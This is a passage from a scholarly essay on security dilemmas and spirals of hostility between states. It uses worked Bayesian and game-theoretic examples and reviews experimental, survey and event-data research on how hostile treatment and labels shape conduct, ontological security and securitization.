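P(greedy, given that Alter arms) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

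Ego is now somewhat more suspicious, and it has made no mistake. But suppose its officials forget that Alter is frightened. Their weapons point at somebody else, so it does not occur to them that Alter might mind. They assume that a security-seeking Alter, with nothing to fear, would arm with a probability of only 0.1:

P(greedy, given that Alter arms) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

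These officials have seen the same thing and done the sum correctly, but they now think that Alter is probably greedy.

If Alter is security-seeking, it will arm six times in ten. When it does not arm, a careful Ego's estimate falls sharply, to about 0.10. A careful Ego sometimes gets a false alarm when Alter arms, but over many cases with a security-seeking Alter, its estimate averages 0.27, slightly below where it began. A forgetful Ego becomes steadily more suspicious of this harmless neighbour, and its estimate averages 0.49.

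In *Three Types of Spirals*, a teaching note, Van Evera describes the forgetful kind of conflict. States often fail to realise that they threaten others, so they think the hostility they have provoked is unprovoked and respond with more of their own. One of his examples is the American advance in 1950 towards the Yalu river, on China's border with North Korea. Washington did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping American troops away from the river. Van Evera distinguishes such blunders from conflicts in which a state knows that its weapons will frighten a neighbour but sees no other way to be safe, and from those in which leaders threaten others in the mistaken belief that this will make the others give way.

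Ego's next move depends on what it could lose. The table uses invented numbers and lists Ego's result first and Alter's second.

| | Alter holds back | Alter arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego holds back** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **Ego arms** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Ego is considering standing down. A security-seeking Alter would also stand down, while a greedy one would take advantage. If p is the probability that Alter is greedy, Ego's expected payoff is 4(1 − p) − 2p from standing down and 3(1 − p) from staying armed. Standing down is better only if p is below one third, so Ego would have stood down at 0.3 but will not at 0.39. Even a careful Ego may therefore stay armed when both states want peace.

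Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive this threshold in a general form and show that peace requires both states to be below it. Even if Alter is quite sure that Ego is harmless, Alter will arm if it knows that Ego suspects it, because it will expect Ego to arm.

The threshold also depends on how much a state would suffer if its rival took advantage of it, which Jervis thought mattered most. If Ego would lose 1 instead of 2, perhaps because it had better defences, the threshold would rise to one half. A careful Ego could then stand down, though a forgetful one, whose belief in its rival's hostility is 0.79, still would not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see what other states would do. Austria had strong neighbours on every side, and its leaders claimed a right to interfere in other countries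 before revolutions there could spread.

Kydd later argued, in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, that spirals between two security-seeking states are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Better information helps such states recognise each other, so a larger share of the remaining conflicts involve a greedy state. If Kydd is right, a rival that looks hostile usually is, and such self-fulfilling prophecies should be fairly rare.

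Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that his result need not hold when states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose Ego calls its fleet home, and Alter's lookouts mistake this for preparations to attack. Alter arms. If both sides know about the mistake, Ego can try again, and two security-seeking states eventually settle into peace. But if Ego does not know how the move looked to Alter, it sees only that Alter armed after a friendly gesture. This can trap the two states in a permanent conflict in which neither learns anything more about the other. Ego here resembles the forgetful officials, but with a better excuse, since as far as it knows, it gave Alter nothing to fear. (The states in this model care only about the present round. Real governments sometimes take a risk now in order to win trust later, which might get them out of the trap.)

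In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) argue that cooperation can fail even between states that are sure of each other. In their model, each state can be certain that the other would return its cooperation, and certain that the other knows this, yet both still arm because one of them has a doubt further along the chain of beliefs about what the other thinks it thinks. Talking beforehand often does not prevent this.

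In all of these models, Alter arms, as Ego predicted, and may be more afraid than before, but a security-seeking Alter would still prefer mutual cooperation. Officials in Ego who think that Alter is greedy are still wrong at the end. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, wrote that if the two sides in such a dilemma could read each other's archives, they would avoid much of the conflict. Reading the archives would not help if the conflict had already changed what the two sides wanted.

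### A spiral in which aims do change

A simple model, invented here purely as an illustration, shows how Ego's belief about Alter's aims could come true. Let h stand for Alter's hostility, meaning how much it values harm to Ego for its own sake, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ego's treatment of Alter runs from friendly to hostile on the same scale. In each round, h moves by a quarter of the gap between its present value and the treatment:

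new h = h + ¼ × (treatment − h)

Alter's h starts at 0.1. Suppose the harshness of Ego's treatment roughly matches its suspicion that Alter is greedy, which is about 0.8 for the forgetful officials. Then h rises to 0.275 after one round, 0.406 after two, and 0.505 after three.

The results in the table still apply, but Alter now adds to its own result h times whatever Ego loses. When both hold back, Ego loses nothing and Alter gets 4. When Alter exploits a restrained Ego, Ego loses 2 and Alter gets 3 + 2h, which is more than 4 once h passes 0.5. So after three rounds, Alter would rather exploit Ego than cooperate with it. The officials' belief about Alter was false when they formed it, but it led them to treat Alter in a way that made it true.

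If the officials had remembered Alter's fright and kept their treatment at 0.39, h would have risen towards 0.39 and no further. Alter would have resented Ego but still preferred to cooperate. Even a careful Ego can make an enemy of Alter, because its estimate rises each time it sees Alter arm. If a frightened Alter armed five rounds in a row, which has about a 1 in 13 chance of happening, h would pass 0.5 in the fifth.

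These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If h moved by a tenth of the gap instead of a quarter, Alter would need nine rounds of treatment at 0.8 to turn hostile. If Alter resented Ego's gains as much as it enjoyed Ego's losses, it would turn hostile once h passed one sixth, which happens in the first round. The model also makes hostility too easy to undo, since a single round of treatment at 0.1 would bring h down to 0.40. Wendt's account of deeply held roles suggests that h should fall more slowly. h might also jump for reasons that have little to do with Ego, such as Alter electing a new council.

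If h does not change, Alter's aims stay fixed, as they do in Kydd's model. Constructivists think h changes enough to matter. The arithmetic shows that their position is coherent, but not how much h changes in real life.

### What a rival would do if it had nothing to fear

A frightened Alter and a hostile Alter both arm against an armed Ego, but they differ in what they would do if they knew that Ego would hold back. The frightened Alter would hold back too, because it likes mutual restraint best, while the hostile Alter would take advantage. Acharya and Ramsay similarly define a trustworthy state as one whose best response to cooperation is to cooperate.

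A state that was greedy from the start would also exploit Ego's restraint, so constructivists need evidence of what Alter would have done both before and after the hostile treatment began.

Such evidence is hard to find, because no state can be certain that another will hold back. An experimenter can promise a player that the partner will cooperate, but governments cannot bind their successors. Even if Alter trusts Ego's present king, it may seize an advantage now in case the next king is worse. Fear can also lead a state to expand. Jervis explained Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly by its need for supplies that it could not count on in wartime. If new weapons let Alter gain a lot and lose little from a surprise attack, it might exploit a restrained Ego without wishing it any more harm than before.

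Stalin's approval of North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 is one case that comes close to the test. Jervis concludes that Stalin approved it only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. So Stalin was willing to take advantage of a rival he expected to hold back. But this does not show when he began to want South Korea, or whether he wanted it for its own sake or to make the Soviet Union safer.

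In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign minister, privately told an American journalist that Moscow would respond to Western concessions with further demands rather than concessions of its own. This is valuable evidence, but it is one man's opinion, and Litvinov was out of favour by then.

Whether an action looks defensive or offensive can also depend on how far back one traces the motive. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 looks defensive if he wanted to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union from the United States. Later research suggests that he also wanted to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which looks offensive. But Jervis thinks Khrushchev cared about Berlin mainly because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and prop up East Germany, which looks defensive again.

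Jervis therefore thinks scholars have to use the archives. If conduct alone revealed a state's motives, he argued, the states themselves would notice that they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. The most useful documents would be records of private discussions, from both before and after relations turned bad, about what to do if the rival disarmed. Outsiders can seldom read such records while the rivalry lasts.

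### When a prophecy defeats itself

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people respond to a prediction in a way that prevents it from coming true. Biggs notes that scholars have paid little attention to such prophecies, though he thinks they may be important.

A prediction of conflict can help cause the conflict or help prevent it, depending partly on what officials think the cause would be. Officials in Ego who believe that Alter is an enemy will probably arm, which frightens Alter, but they have a reason to slow down if they believe that two frightened countries are drifting into a war neither wants. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had in mind *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how European governments stumbled into war in 1914. According to his brother Robert, he said he would not follow a course that let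 somebody write a similar book about October 1962. He also had other reasons for caution, above all the nuclear weapons on both sides.

Such a warning works best if both sides take it seriously. If only Ego becomes cautious and Alter is greedy, Ego gets the −2 in the table.

Arming can also prevent the attack a state expects. Suppose Alter is greedy and Ego, expecting an attack, builds defences strong enough to deter it. Ego was right about Alter's aims, even though no attack comes. But if Ego arms in the same way against a security-seeking Alter, it may frighten Alter into arming and so create the threat it expected. Ego has to choose without knowing which kind of rival it faces. This is why Jervis wrote that anyone who looks for missed chances of conciliation in the Cold War should also ask whether a tougher line would have worked better.

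Merton thought that people could break the circle only by giving up the belief that started it, and he doubted that goodwill or education campaigns would persuade them to. In the Bayesian example, Ego's officials do not have to go that far. They can still think that Alter may be greedy, as long as they remember that their own weapons would also frighten a harmless state. This alone keeps their estimate at 0.39 instead of 0.79.

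If a warning prevents a war by making both sides cautious, the person who gave it looks like an alarmist, while someone whose predictions of hostility helped to cause a war looks wise. The historical record therefore probably makes predictions of hostility seem more accurate than they were.

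## What experiments and event records show about hostile treatment

Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing the prediction. If they choose people at random and tell them that a stranger is hostile, the belief can't be based on what the stranger is like. They can then compare the behaviour of strangers who were expected to be hostile with that of strangers who were expected to be kind.

An experiment can test any of three links in the story of the fort: whether a label such as "hostile natives" affects conduct, whether treatment affects conduct, or whether treatment creates a lasting self-image. Only evidence about self-images or aims can support the constructivist claim, and very few experiments provide any.

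### Competitive players

In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, the psychologists Kelley and Stahelski (1970) drew on earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments to argue that a competitive player, who cheats from the start, soon provokes even a cooperative partner into cheating. Every partner he meets therefore ends up competing with him, and he concludes that everyone is competitive. A cooperative player finds that some partners return the cooperation and others don't, and concludes that people vary.

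The competitive player correctly observes that the people who play against him compete, but he doesn't notice that his own treatment of them caused some of it. He therefore wrongly concludes that they are competitive by nature. Their aims need not have changed, because a cooperative person who keeps getting cheated has good reason to stop cooperating.

The evidence was correlational, so it cannot show that competitiveness causes the gloomy belief. Some players may have become competitive because they had already met many competitive people. Later tests also raised doubts about the theory. Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, wrote that other researchers had seriously questioned how general it was and that some data seemed to contradict it. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, judged that earlier tests had left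 its validity in some doubt.

The game may be partly responsible for the pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants to protect himself has to make the same move as one who wants to cheat. Dale Miller and John Holmes tested 70 female students in 1975 and found the pattern in a game like the original, but not in one with a wider choice of moves. Governments usually have a wider choice too. A frightened state can sometimes build defences that are useless for attack, which may let its rival see that it is frightened.

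### The noise weapon

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, came closer to testing all three links. They recruited 108 male students at the University of Minnesota, in groups of three strangers. One student in each group, the target, competed against the other two in turn on reaction speed. The players took turns controlling a "noise weapon", which played a sound in the opponent's headphones to distract him. Its settings ran from 1, which most people did not mind, to 6, which almost everyone found very irritating.

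Before the contest, the first opponent read a questionnaire that the target had supposedly filled in but the experimenters had written. Half of these opponents read about a man who loved contact sports and called himself cruel, aggressive and competitive. The other half read about a kind, passive man who liked sailing and writing poetry.

The hostile label affected how students treated the target. Of the 18 students who expected a hostile man, 11 set the noise at an average level in the upper half of the scale, compared with 5 of the 18 who expected a kind one. This treatment then affected how the targets acted. They knew nothing about the questionnaires, but they answered loud noise with loud noise. Afterwards, the students who had expected a hostile man rated the target as much more aggressive by nature. One student explained his own choices by saying, "Aggressive people play hard. I was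 just playing his game."

Each target then faced a new opponent who had heard nothing about him. The experimenters had told half the targets that the noise people choose depends on what kind of person they are, and the other half that it depends on how their opponent treats them. Between the two contests, they repeated the message and reinforced it with slanted questions. The table gives the average noise level the targets chose.

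| | Target labelled hostile | Target labelled kind |
|---|---|---|
| First opponent; target told that noise reflects character | 4.12 | 3.17 |
| First opponent; target told that noise reflects treatment | 3.92 | 3.02 |
| New opponent; target told that noise reflects character | 4.30 | 2.70 |
| New opponent; target told that noise reflects treatment | 3.35 | 3.77 |

The label's effect carried over to the new opponent only among targets who had been told that their choices reflected their character. The difference appeared in the first round, when the target controlled the weapon and the new opponent had not yet done anything to him, so the targets who used louder noise could not have been retaliating.

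This experiment is the best laboratory evidence for the constructivist claim, but it also limits the claim. Hostile treatment produced lasting hostility only when the targets also saw their response as part of their own character, and an experimenter had to suggest this to them. Governments more often tell their citizens that a rival has forced them to arm, which resembles telling the students that their use of noise reflected how they had been treated. If states worked like these students, hostility would outlast its cause mainly where leaders had persuaded people that fighting back was part of the national character.

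Snyder and Swann wrote that some of their targets had become truly hostile persons, which seems far too strong. They never checked how the targets saw themselves, because they worried that asking would give the experiment away. Each of the four conditions had only nine targets. Noise also helped a player win, so the louder targets may have learned a tactic rather than become hostile. Because every target had a label, the results cannot show how much the hostile label raised the noise and how much the kind label lowered it.

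The new opponent was also a stranger. Wendt's theory concerns how Alter would treat Ego after Ego had changed its behavior. The experiment did not test this, because no participant faced the first opponent again.

Later work found that expecting a behavior from someone does not always bring it out. *Why does behavioral confirmation occur?* (1994) reports an experiment in which people talked to women they believed to be obese or of normal weight. The women came to behave as the stereotype predicted when the other person was trying to form a stable impression of them, but not when that person was trying to keep the conversation smooth. By analogy, a diplomat who goes to a meeting to find out what the other side is like may be more likely to bring out the behavior he expects than one who mainly wants the meeting to go smoothly.

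Psychologists have also found that some people who expect an unfriendly partner are especially nice to him, and that he is nice in return. Swann's later research suggested that people who are sure of their own character tend to resist a false label and may change the mind of the person who holds it. A country whose people firmly agree on what it stands for might therefore be harder to turn into an enemy than one whose people are still arguing about it.

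### The name of the game

A label can also describe a situation instead of a person, as the word "race" does. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which they called the Wall Street Game for some students and the Community Game for others. The rules and payoffs were the same. In the first round, about two thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game. People who knew the players had predicted how each would behave. They expected the name to matter much less than it did, and a player's reputation did not predict whether he cooperated. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots, gave similar results.

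The experiment tests whether a label changes conduct, but not why. Students who heard "Wall Street" may have wanted to beat their partner, or they may have expected their partner to try to beat them. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Social Framing Effects* (2012), using the names Community Game and Stock Market Game. The name made the same difference when both players chose at once, but the difference disappeared when they moved one after the other or when only one of them had a choice. The name therefore seems to have changed what players expected of each other, because a change in their desire to cooperate should also have affected them when they had no need to guess what their partner would do.

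If the label "race" works in the same way, it could lead both countries to act more competitively because each expects the other to, even if neither country's goals change. That would do real damage, but of a kind game theorists already understand. An hour-long laboratory experiment cannot show how hearing such a label for ten years affects people.

### Ordinary Americans and Chinese

Experiments about nations mostly measure fear and support for policies. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) reports three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. People felt more threatened when their side was militarily weaker, as realists predict. Sharing an identity with the other side made them feel less threatened, as constructivists predict, and more willing to cooperate with it economically. In two of the three experiments, the effect of power depended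 on identity, and vice versa.

This supports Wendt's remark about British and North Korean nuclear weapons. But the experimenters supplied the identity, so the results do not show that treatment by others creates one. A survey experiment published by Mark Bell and Kai Quek in 2018 also complicates the idea that shared identity explains restraint. They found that Chinese citizens were as reluctant to use force against democracies as people in Western democracies are, although China is not a democracy.

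Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. People in both countries tended to miss how their own side's defensive steps looked to the other, a failure that drives security dilemmas. This tendency was stronger among Chinese respondents. The researchers also asked people to take the rival's perspective, a standard recommendation for calming such conflicts. Doing so changed which policies people supported, but often towards escalation. People who already think a rival threatens their country's goals may imagine its point of view and conclude that it plans to threaten those goals.

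*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), however, reanalyses survey data from both countries and reports that taking the rival's perspective reduces support for escalation, while nationalism increases it. This preprint has not been peer reviewed. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, agrees with Kertzer and colleagues and warns that taking the rival's perspective can make matters worse when people already feel threatened.

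Abbe also reviews evidence that Americans tend to explain what others do by their character, whereas East Asians consider a broader range of causes. Considering more causes evidently does not mean that people will choose a charitable explanation, since she finds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American views may be becoming as negative.

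Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, tested the remedy that helped the careful Ego. In surveys in early 2020 and mid-2023, they reminded people in the United States and China that each country's defences can frighten the other. They also mentioned trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the difference between offensive and defensive arms. None of these reminders did much to reduce people's sense of threat. But a sentence or two in a survey is a weak treatment, and officials who study a rival for a living might learn the lesson better.

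Other experiments bear more directly on how treatment affects conduct. In 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about a leader who makes concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if, for example, the leader invoked China's peaceful identity, said conflict would harm the country's development or accepted mediation by the United Nations. It fell only if he backed down after American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks. So a threat can make a Chinese leader less able to compromise even if his own goals haven't changed.

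Kinder treatment can work too, and the side offering it may expect too little from it. In paired experiments in Japan and China, Quek and colleagues found that direct Japanese apologies for the war had positive effects. Japanese participants thought the apologies more sincere than Chinese participants did, but they also underestimated how willing the Chinese were to reconcile. Displays of toughness may achieve less than the side making them expects. In three experiments Quek published in 2016, players paid to show their resolve, but their opponents did not give way as the players had expected.

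Eddy Yeung and Quek came nearest to measuring a desire to harm a rival for its own sake (h in the earlier model), in a survey experiment run during the US–China trade war and published in 2022. When both countries stood to gain from trade, people wanted their own to gain more. But when the other country would lose, concern for its people offset this preference, even though the two countries were rivals. This counts against the idea that a trade war soon makes people enjoy a rival's losses. But the experiment does not show what people wanted before the tariffs began, and they might feel differently about military power.

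People's willingness to cooperate with a rival can also change without a change in how they feel about it. Samuel Chan and Quek (2024) tested the arguments the Chinese government uses to calm anti-foreign sentiment. The arguments made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, but did not always make them like it more.

As of October 2026, no published survey experiment seems to have tested how describing AI as a race affects people in either country. Researchers could run a simple one by telling some Chinese respondents, chosen at random, that American officials describe AI as a race China must lose, and telling others that the officials describe it as a shared problem. Asking whether China should spend more on AI would measure only views about conduct. To learn about aims, the researchers would also have to ask what China should do if the United States gave up the contest for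 good, and ask the same people again months later.

### What governments do to each other

Political scientists can study states directly with event data. They go through news reports, by hand or by computer, and score each action one government takes toward another on a scale from very hostile to very cooperative. They then test whether one state's past conduct helps predict what the other does next.

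Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, complained that earlier studies of this kind had measured conduct badly and largely ignored China. Their book *Three-Way Street* (1990) examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989, and found that the three countries reciprocated both cooperation and hostility. Relations improved in the later decades of that period, in a pattern they called "two steps forward, one step back." This is good evidence, drawn from real governments over four decades, that how a state is treated affects how it acts.

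A rival explanation is that governments mostly follow bureaucratic routine and do this month what they did last month. To see how the statistics separate the two, suppose B's monthly score follows this invented rule, with negative numbers for hostility:

B this month = 0.5 × (B last month) + 0.4 × (A last month)

The 0.5 represents routine and the 0.4 represents reciprocity. Suppose both states start at 0, and A then has one very hostile month at −10 before returning to 0. B's score falls to −4 the next month, then recovers to −2, then −1, and is soon close to 0.

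This rule doesn't refer to what B wants. A state that had always wanted only safety could follow it, hitting back to discourage further attacks and then calming down. A greedy state that had learned to be careful could follow it too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the point famous with tit for tat, a strategy in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player can follow it for many rounds without any change in its preferences.

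A change in aims would look more like a change in the rule's constant. Suppose A's hostile month left B with a lasting grudge that subtracted 1 from B's score every month. B would eventually settle at −2, even if A behaved neutrally. This pattern would be worth looking for, but it would not prove the constructivist case, because B might instead have become permanently more afraid or elected somebody who had disliked A all along. Researchers who estimate one constant for 40 years assume that no such shift occurred.

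The order of events can also mislead. If B's officials expect A to do something hostile, they may respond before A does it, and B will look like the aggressor in the data. Both states may also be reacting to a third state, or to events the newspapers missed.

Later studies found reciprocity elsewhere. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* examined 12 pairs of states and found it in nearly all of those in sustained conflict. *Detecting reciprocity at global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) applied a different statistical method to computer-coded events and found many pairs that reciprocate. These pairs were more likely to punish a hostile act, but also quicker to return to cooperation after a single one. If that is typical, most hostile acts leave little lasting resentment, although pairs that still cooperate are the least likely to hold grudges.

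Similar data exist for present-day China. *Testing Power Transition Theory Using Time Series Trends* (Plithides and Tsai, 2022), a draft conference paper, gathers 52,189 Chinese actions towards the United States since 1994. Researchers studying reciprocity could use such a record to test whether China's conduct became lastingly more hostile after American export controls. They still could not determine from it whether resentment or fear caused any change.

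In a pilot survey described in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, experts were asked to imagine that certain events in US–China relations had gone differently. Their assessments of China's present intentions hardly changed, whatever their school of thought. American policy may have made little difference to what China wants. But the experts could only guess at the alternative history, and those who think intentions are fixed would be expected to answer this way.

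### From students to governments

Kertzer compared the results of 162 experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups. This makes the surveys more useful as evidence about leaders than they might seem. It doesn't help much with the noise experiment, because the students chose a noise level alone and within seconds, while governments decide more slowly and collectively.

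In three large experiments published in 2022, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that make people more hawkish, whether or not the group had a leader. In 2025, another team that included Kertzer reported that groups initially estimate an adversary's resolve to be higher than individuals do, and revise that estimate less when they receive new information. If governments behave like these groups, they may hold a mistaken belief that a rival is hostile for longer than an individual would, and the rival's restraint may do less to change it.

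Governments also contain people who disagree. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for how hawkish the president was. A rival's hostile act could therefore make a government more hostile by giving hawks more influence, without changing anyone's mind, as with Alter's officers. Snyder and Swann's experiment could not show this effect because its targets were individuals, with no advisers to promote and no opponents who might replace them.

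The students also had no archives and probably forget the noise within a week, but a ministry can keep a record of an insult for a century and teach it to people born later. It can also keep records of why it once trusted the rival. Laboratory experiments are too short to show which of these records its officials will consult.

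## Why hostile roles last and how the Soviet–American one ended

American and Soviet governments treated each other as enemies for about 40 years, under nine American presidents, and then stopped within about five years. Fear explains much of why the hostility lasted, since each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against the other. But Wendt thought hostile roles also tend to sustain themselves. A state that behaves generously among suspicious rivals usually loses by it, so generous behaviour dies out. Governments also like to keep a role they know, because it spares them uncertainty and they have made promises to allies and voters that depend on it. Wendt guessed that the United States would be more reluctant to give up its role as leader of anticommunist crusades than its role as promoter of human rights.

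### Attached to a rival

Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, went further and argued that a state can come to prefer its rivalry to peace. In her account, some rivals who seem to want only safety turn down chances to get it because states also seek ontological security, a stable sense of who one is, as opposed to physical safety. She took the term from the sociologist Anthony Giddens.

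Nobody could get through a day if they stopped to weigh every danger, so people rely on routines, which settle most questions without thought. Many of those routines involve other people. Mitzen gives the example of an actor who waits tables while he looks for parts. He thinks of himself as an actor, but everyone he deals with treats him as a waiter, and after ten years he sees little point in auditioning again.

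Something similar could happen to two states that each want only safety but suspect the other of wanting more. Both arm year after year. Each learns to predict the other's actions well without learning what the other wants, and its planners know which border to watch and which weapons to order. Their dealings reinforce each state's role as a competitor every day but never support its private idea of itself as peaceful. Mitzen argues that the competitive role eventually replaces the peaceful self-image. Such a state is not greedy, because it wants nothing in particular from its rival, but it is always ready to fight and would rather keep the conflict than lose its sense of who it is.

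In Jervis's spiral model, uncertainty traps two states in a conflict they would both like to leave, whereas Mitzen argues that the states stay in it because they are attached to the certainty it gives them.

The payoffs from the earlier arms race can show what difference this makes. Each side got 4 if both held back and 0 if both armed. Suppose that Ego also values the familiar rivalry itself at 5 (an invented number), which it gets only when both sides arm. It now prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. If p is the chance that Alter will arm, Ego stands down only if:

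4(1 − p) − 2p > 3(1 − p) + 5p, that is, if p < 1/8

Without the attachment, Ego would have stood down at any chance below one third. Even with the attachment, Ego would hold back if it were certain that Alter would, because 4 is more than 3. So asking what a state would do if it had nothing to fear separates a hostile state from a frightened one, but it would not identify a state of Mitzen's kind. A better sign would be that the state avoids finding out whether its rival would hold back. It might turn away inspectors, dismiss friendly offers without discussing them, or provoke a rival that had begun to relax.

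Mitzen thinks states differ in how attached they are to their routines. Some hold them loosely enough to learn from a rival's generous act, while others treat the routine as an end in itself and become anxious when anything disturbs it. She suggests that the Oslo peace process of the 1990s failed partly because it relied on Israelis and Palestinians learning to trust each other through small steps, when both sides were too attached to their routines to learn. She may be right, but the growth of Israeli settlements, the bombings, and the murder of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 can explain much of the failure without this attachment. Mitzen presented her article as developing a concept and left the testing for later.

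Many scholars have since taken up the idea, though Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, wrote that the research seemed to have reached an impasse. Browning and Joenniemi, in *Ontological Security, Self-Articulation and the Securitization of Identity*, welcome the concept but argue that other scholars tie it too closely to keeping an identity stable. They say people can also feel secure because they know they can adapt. If they are right, a government might gain confidence from ending a rivalry well.

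### The enemy as part of the nation

David Campbell argued in *Writing Security* (1992) that the United States has depended on descriptions of danger to define its identity. He thought that foreign policy helps to draw the line between the nation and everyone else, whereas the usual view is that a nation exists first and then uses foreign policy to protect itself. Officials who warn of a godless, regimented enemy are also telling Americans that they are a free and God-fearing people. Campbell emphasized NSC-68, a secret American policy paper from 1950 that called for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. The paper also stated that the United States would probably try to build a healthy international community even without a Soviet threat. Campbell took this as a sign that the policy had never been only about the Soviet Union.

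Chengxin Pan applied a similar argument to China in *The "China Threat" in American Self-Imagination* (2004). He argued that American writers present their accounts of the Chinese threat as descriptions of China, but that these accounts depend on a picture of the United States as the indispensable nation, entitled to feel certain of its safety. If Americans see their country this way, a large country they cannot predict or control looks dangerous whatever it does. Pan also worried that policies based on these accounts could bring about the threat they describe.

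A nation needs some way to distinguish itself from others, but it can do so without enmity. Canadians have put a great deal of effort into not being Americans without regarding the United States as an enemy. A simpler reading of the sentence in NSC-68 is that its writers had several aims and the Soviet Union was one of their problems.

In the late 1980s Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on American affairs, joked to Americans that Moscow was about to do something terrible to them by depriving them of an enemy. The following decade was a fair test of whether they needed one. American military spending fell from about 6 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3 per cent by the end of the 1990s, and trade with China grew quickly. Campbell and Pan could point to the "rogue states" that American officials began to worry about, and to the books that already predicted a conflict with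 China, but these were modest replacements for the Soviet Union. The United States seems able to do without a great enemy for at least a decade, even if having one helps Americans feel united.

### Whether a state can need anything

One objection to this account is that it treats states rather like anxious people. Wendt's claim that a state can have a self met the same objection, but Mitzen assumes more, because she attributes an emotional need to the state.

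Mitzen offers three replies. First, realists already assume that states want physical security, as though they had bodies that could die, but it isn't obvious what a state's body would be. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, while its citizens lived on. Second, citizens need a stable group to belong to. Since groups keep themselves distinct partly through their routines with other groups, a state will act as if it needed those routines itself. Third, the assumption would explain why John Foster Dulles, John F. Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan, who had little in common as people, all reacted to Soviet moves with much the same distrust.

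The comparison with physical security shows only that realists have a similar problem. The four Americans faced the same Soviet army and read reports from the same agencies, which may be enough to explain why they reacted alike. The argument from citizens is the best of the three because it places the need in people who can feel anxious, but its strength depends on how many of them care about the rivalry. An engineer who designed missiles for 30 years may have built his life around the Soviet threat, but the American farmers who wanted to sell grain to the Soviet Union had not. In 1981 Reagan lifted an embargo on those sales, as he had promised the farmers.

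*States and ontological security* argues that only states that claim to be their people's main source of ontological security seek it. In other periods, people could look to religion instead. A modern nationalist state would be a good candidate for Mitzen's theory, but a medieval kingdom might not be.

### Declaring a threat

Routines continue without speeches, but a speech often starts or renews a hostile role. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver introduced the concept of securitization in a 1989 working paper. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something, as when a person says "I do" at a wedding. In *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson explain that a speaker first presents something as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the audience accepts this, it also accepts urgent measures that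 it would normally have refused.

President Harry Truman's speech to Congress on 12 March 1947 went through all these steps. Britain had just said it could no longer support the Greek government, which was fighting communist rebels. Truman told Congress that free peoples were in danger of losing their freedom, and that if Greece fell, disorder might spread through the whole Middle East. The Republican Congress had promised voters to cut spending, but Truman asked it for $400 million for Greece and Turkey and for permission to send American military advisers, an unusual request in peacetime. The Senate agreed by 67 votes to 23 and the House by 287 to 107.

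The civil war in Greece was real, and a speaker can securitize a real danger. Securitization theory concerns how people come to treat a danger as a matter of survival and what they then permit.

The audience can also reject a leader's claim that something is a threat. In March 1986, Reagan warned that the left-wing government of Nicaragua was only two days' drive from Texas, and asked for money to arm the rebels fighting it. The House voted the request down that month, though it approved one in June. Wæver wrote in 1995 that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, and by that definition Nicaragua became a security problem as soon as Reagan spoke. A later definition by Wæver and Barry Buzan, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, requires a shared understanding within a political community. The later definition is more useful for explaining why roles last, because if only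 the president believes in a threat, the government will probably stop treating it as one when he leaves office.

Securitization can make a hostile role last because the measures it justifies remain in place after the speech that justified them. In July 1947, Congress passed a law that created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and both still exist. Officials whose job is to watch an enemy will keep finding things to report. According to Baele and Thomson, later scholars came to see such practices, along with images and emotions, as part of securitization, and sometimes as more important than words.

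Wæver thought securitization was usually bad because it moves decisions out of ordinary politics and leaves people fewer occasions to argue about them. He preferred returning issues to normal bargaining, which he called desecuritization. A realist might answer that some dangers are too urgent for that. Either way, a state's aims may not change when an issue is securitized, but its leaders then have fewer reasons to reconsider how they pursue them.

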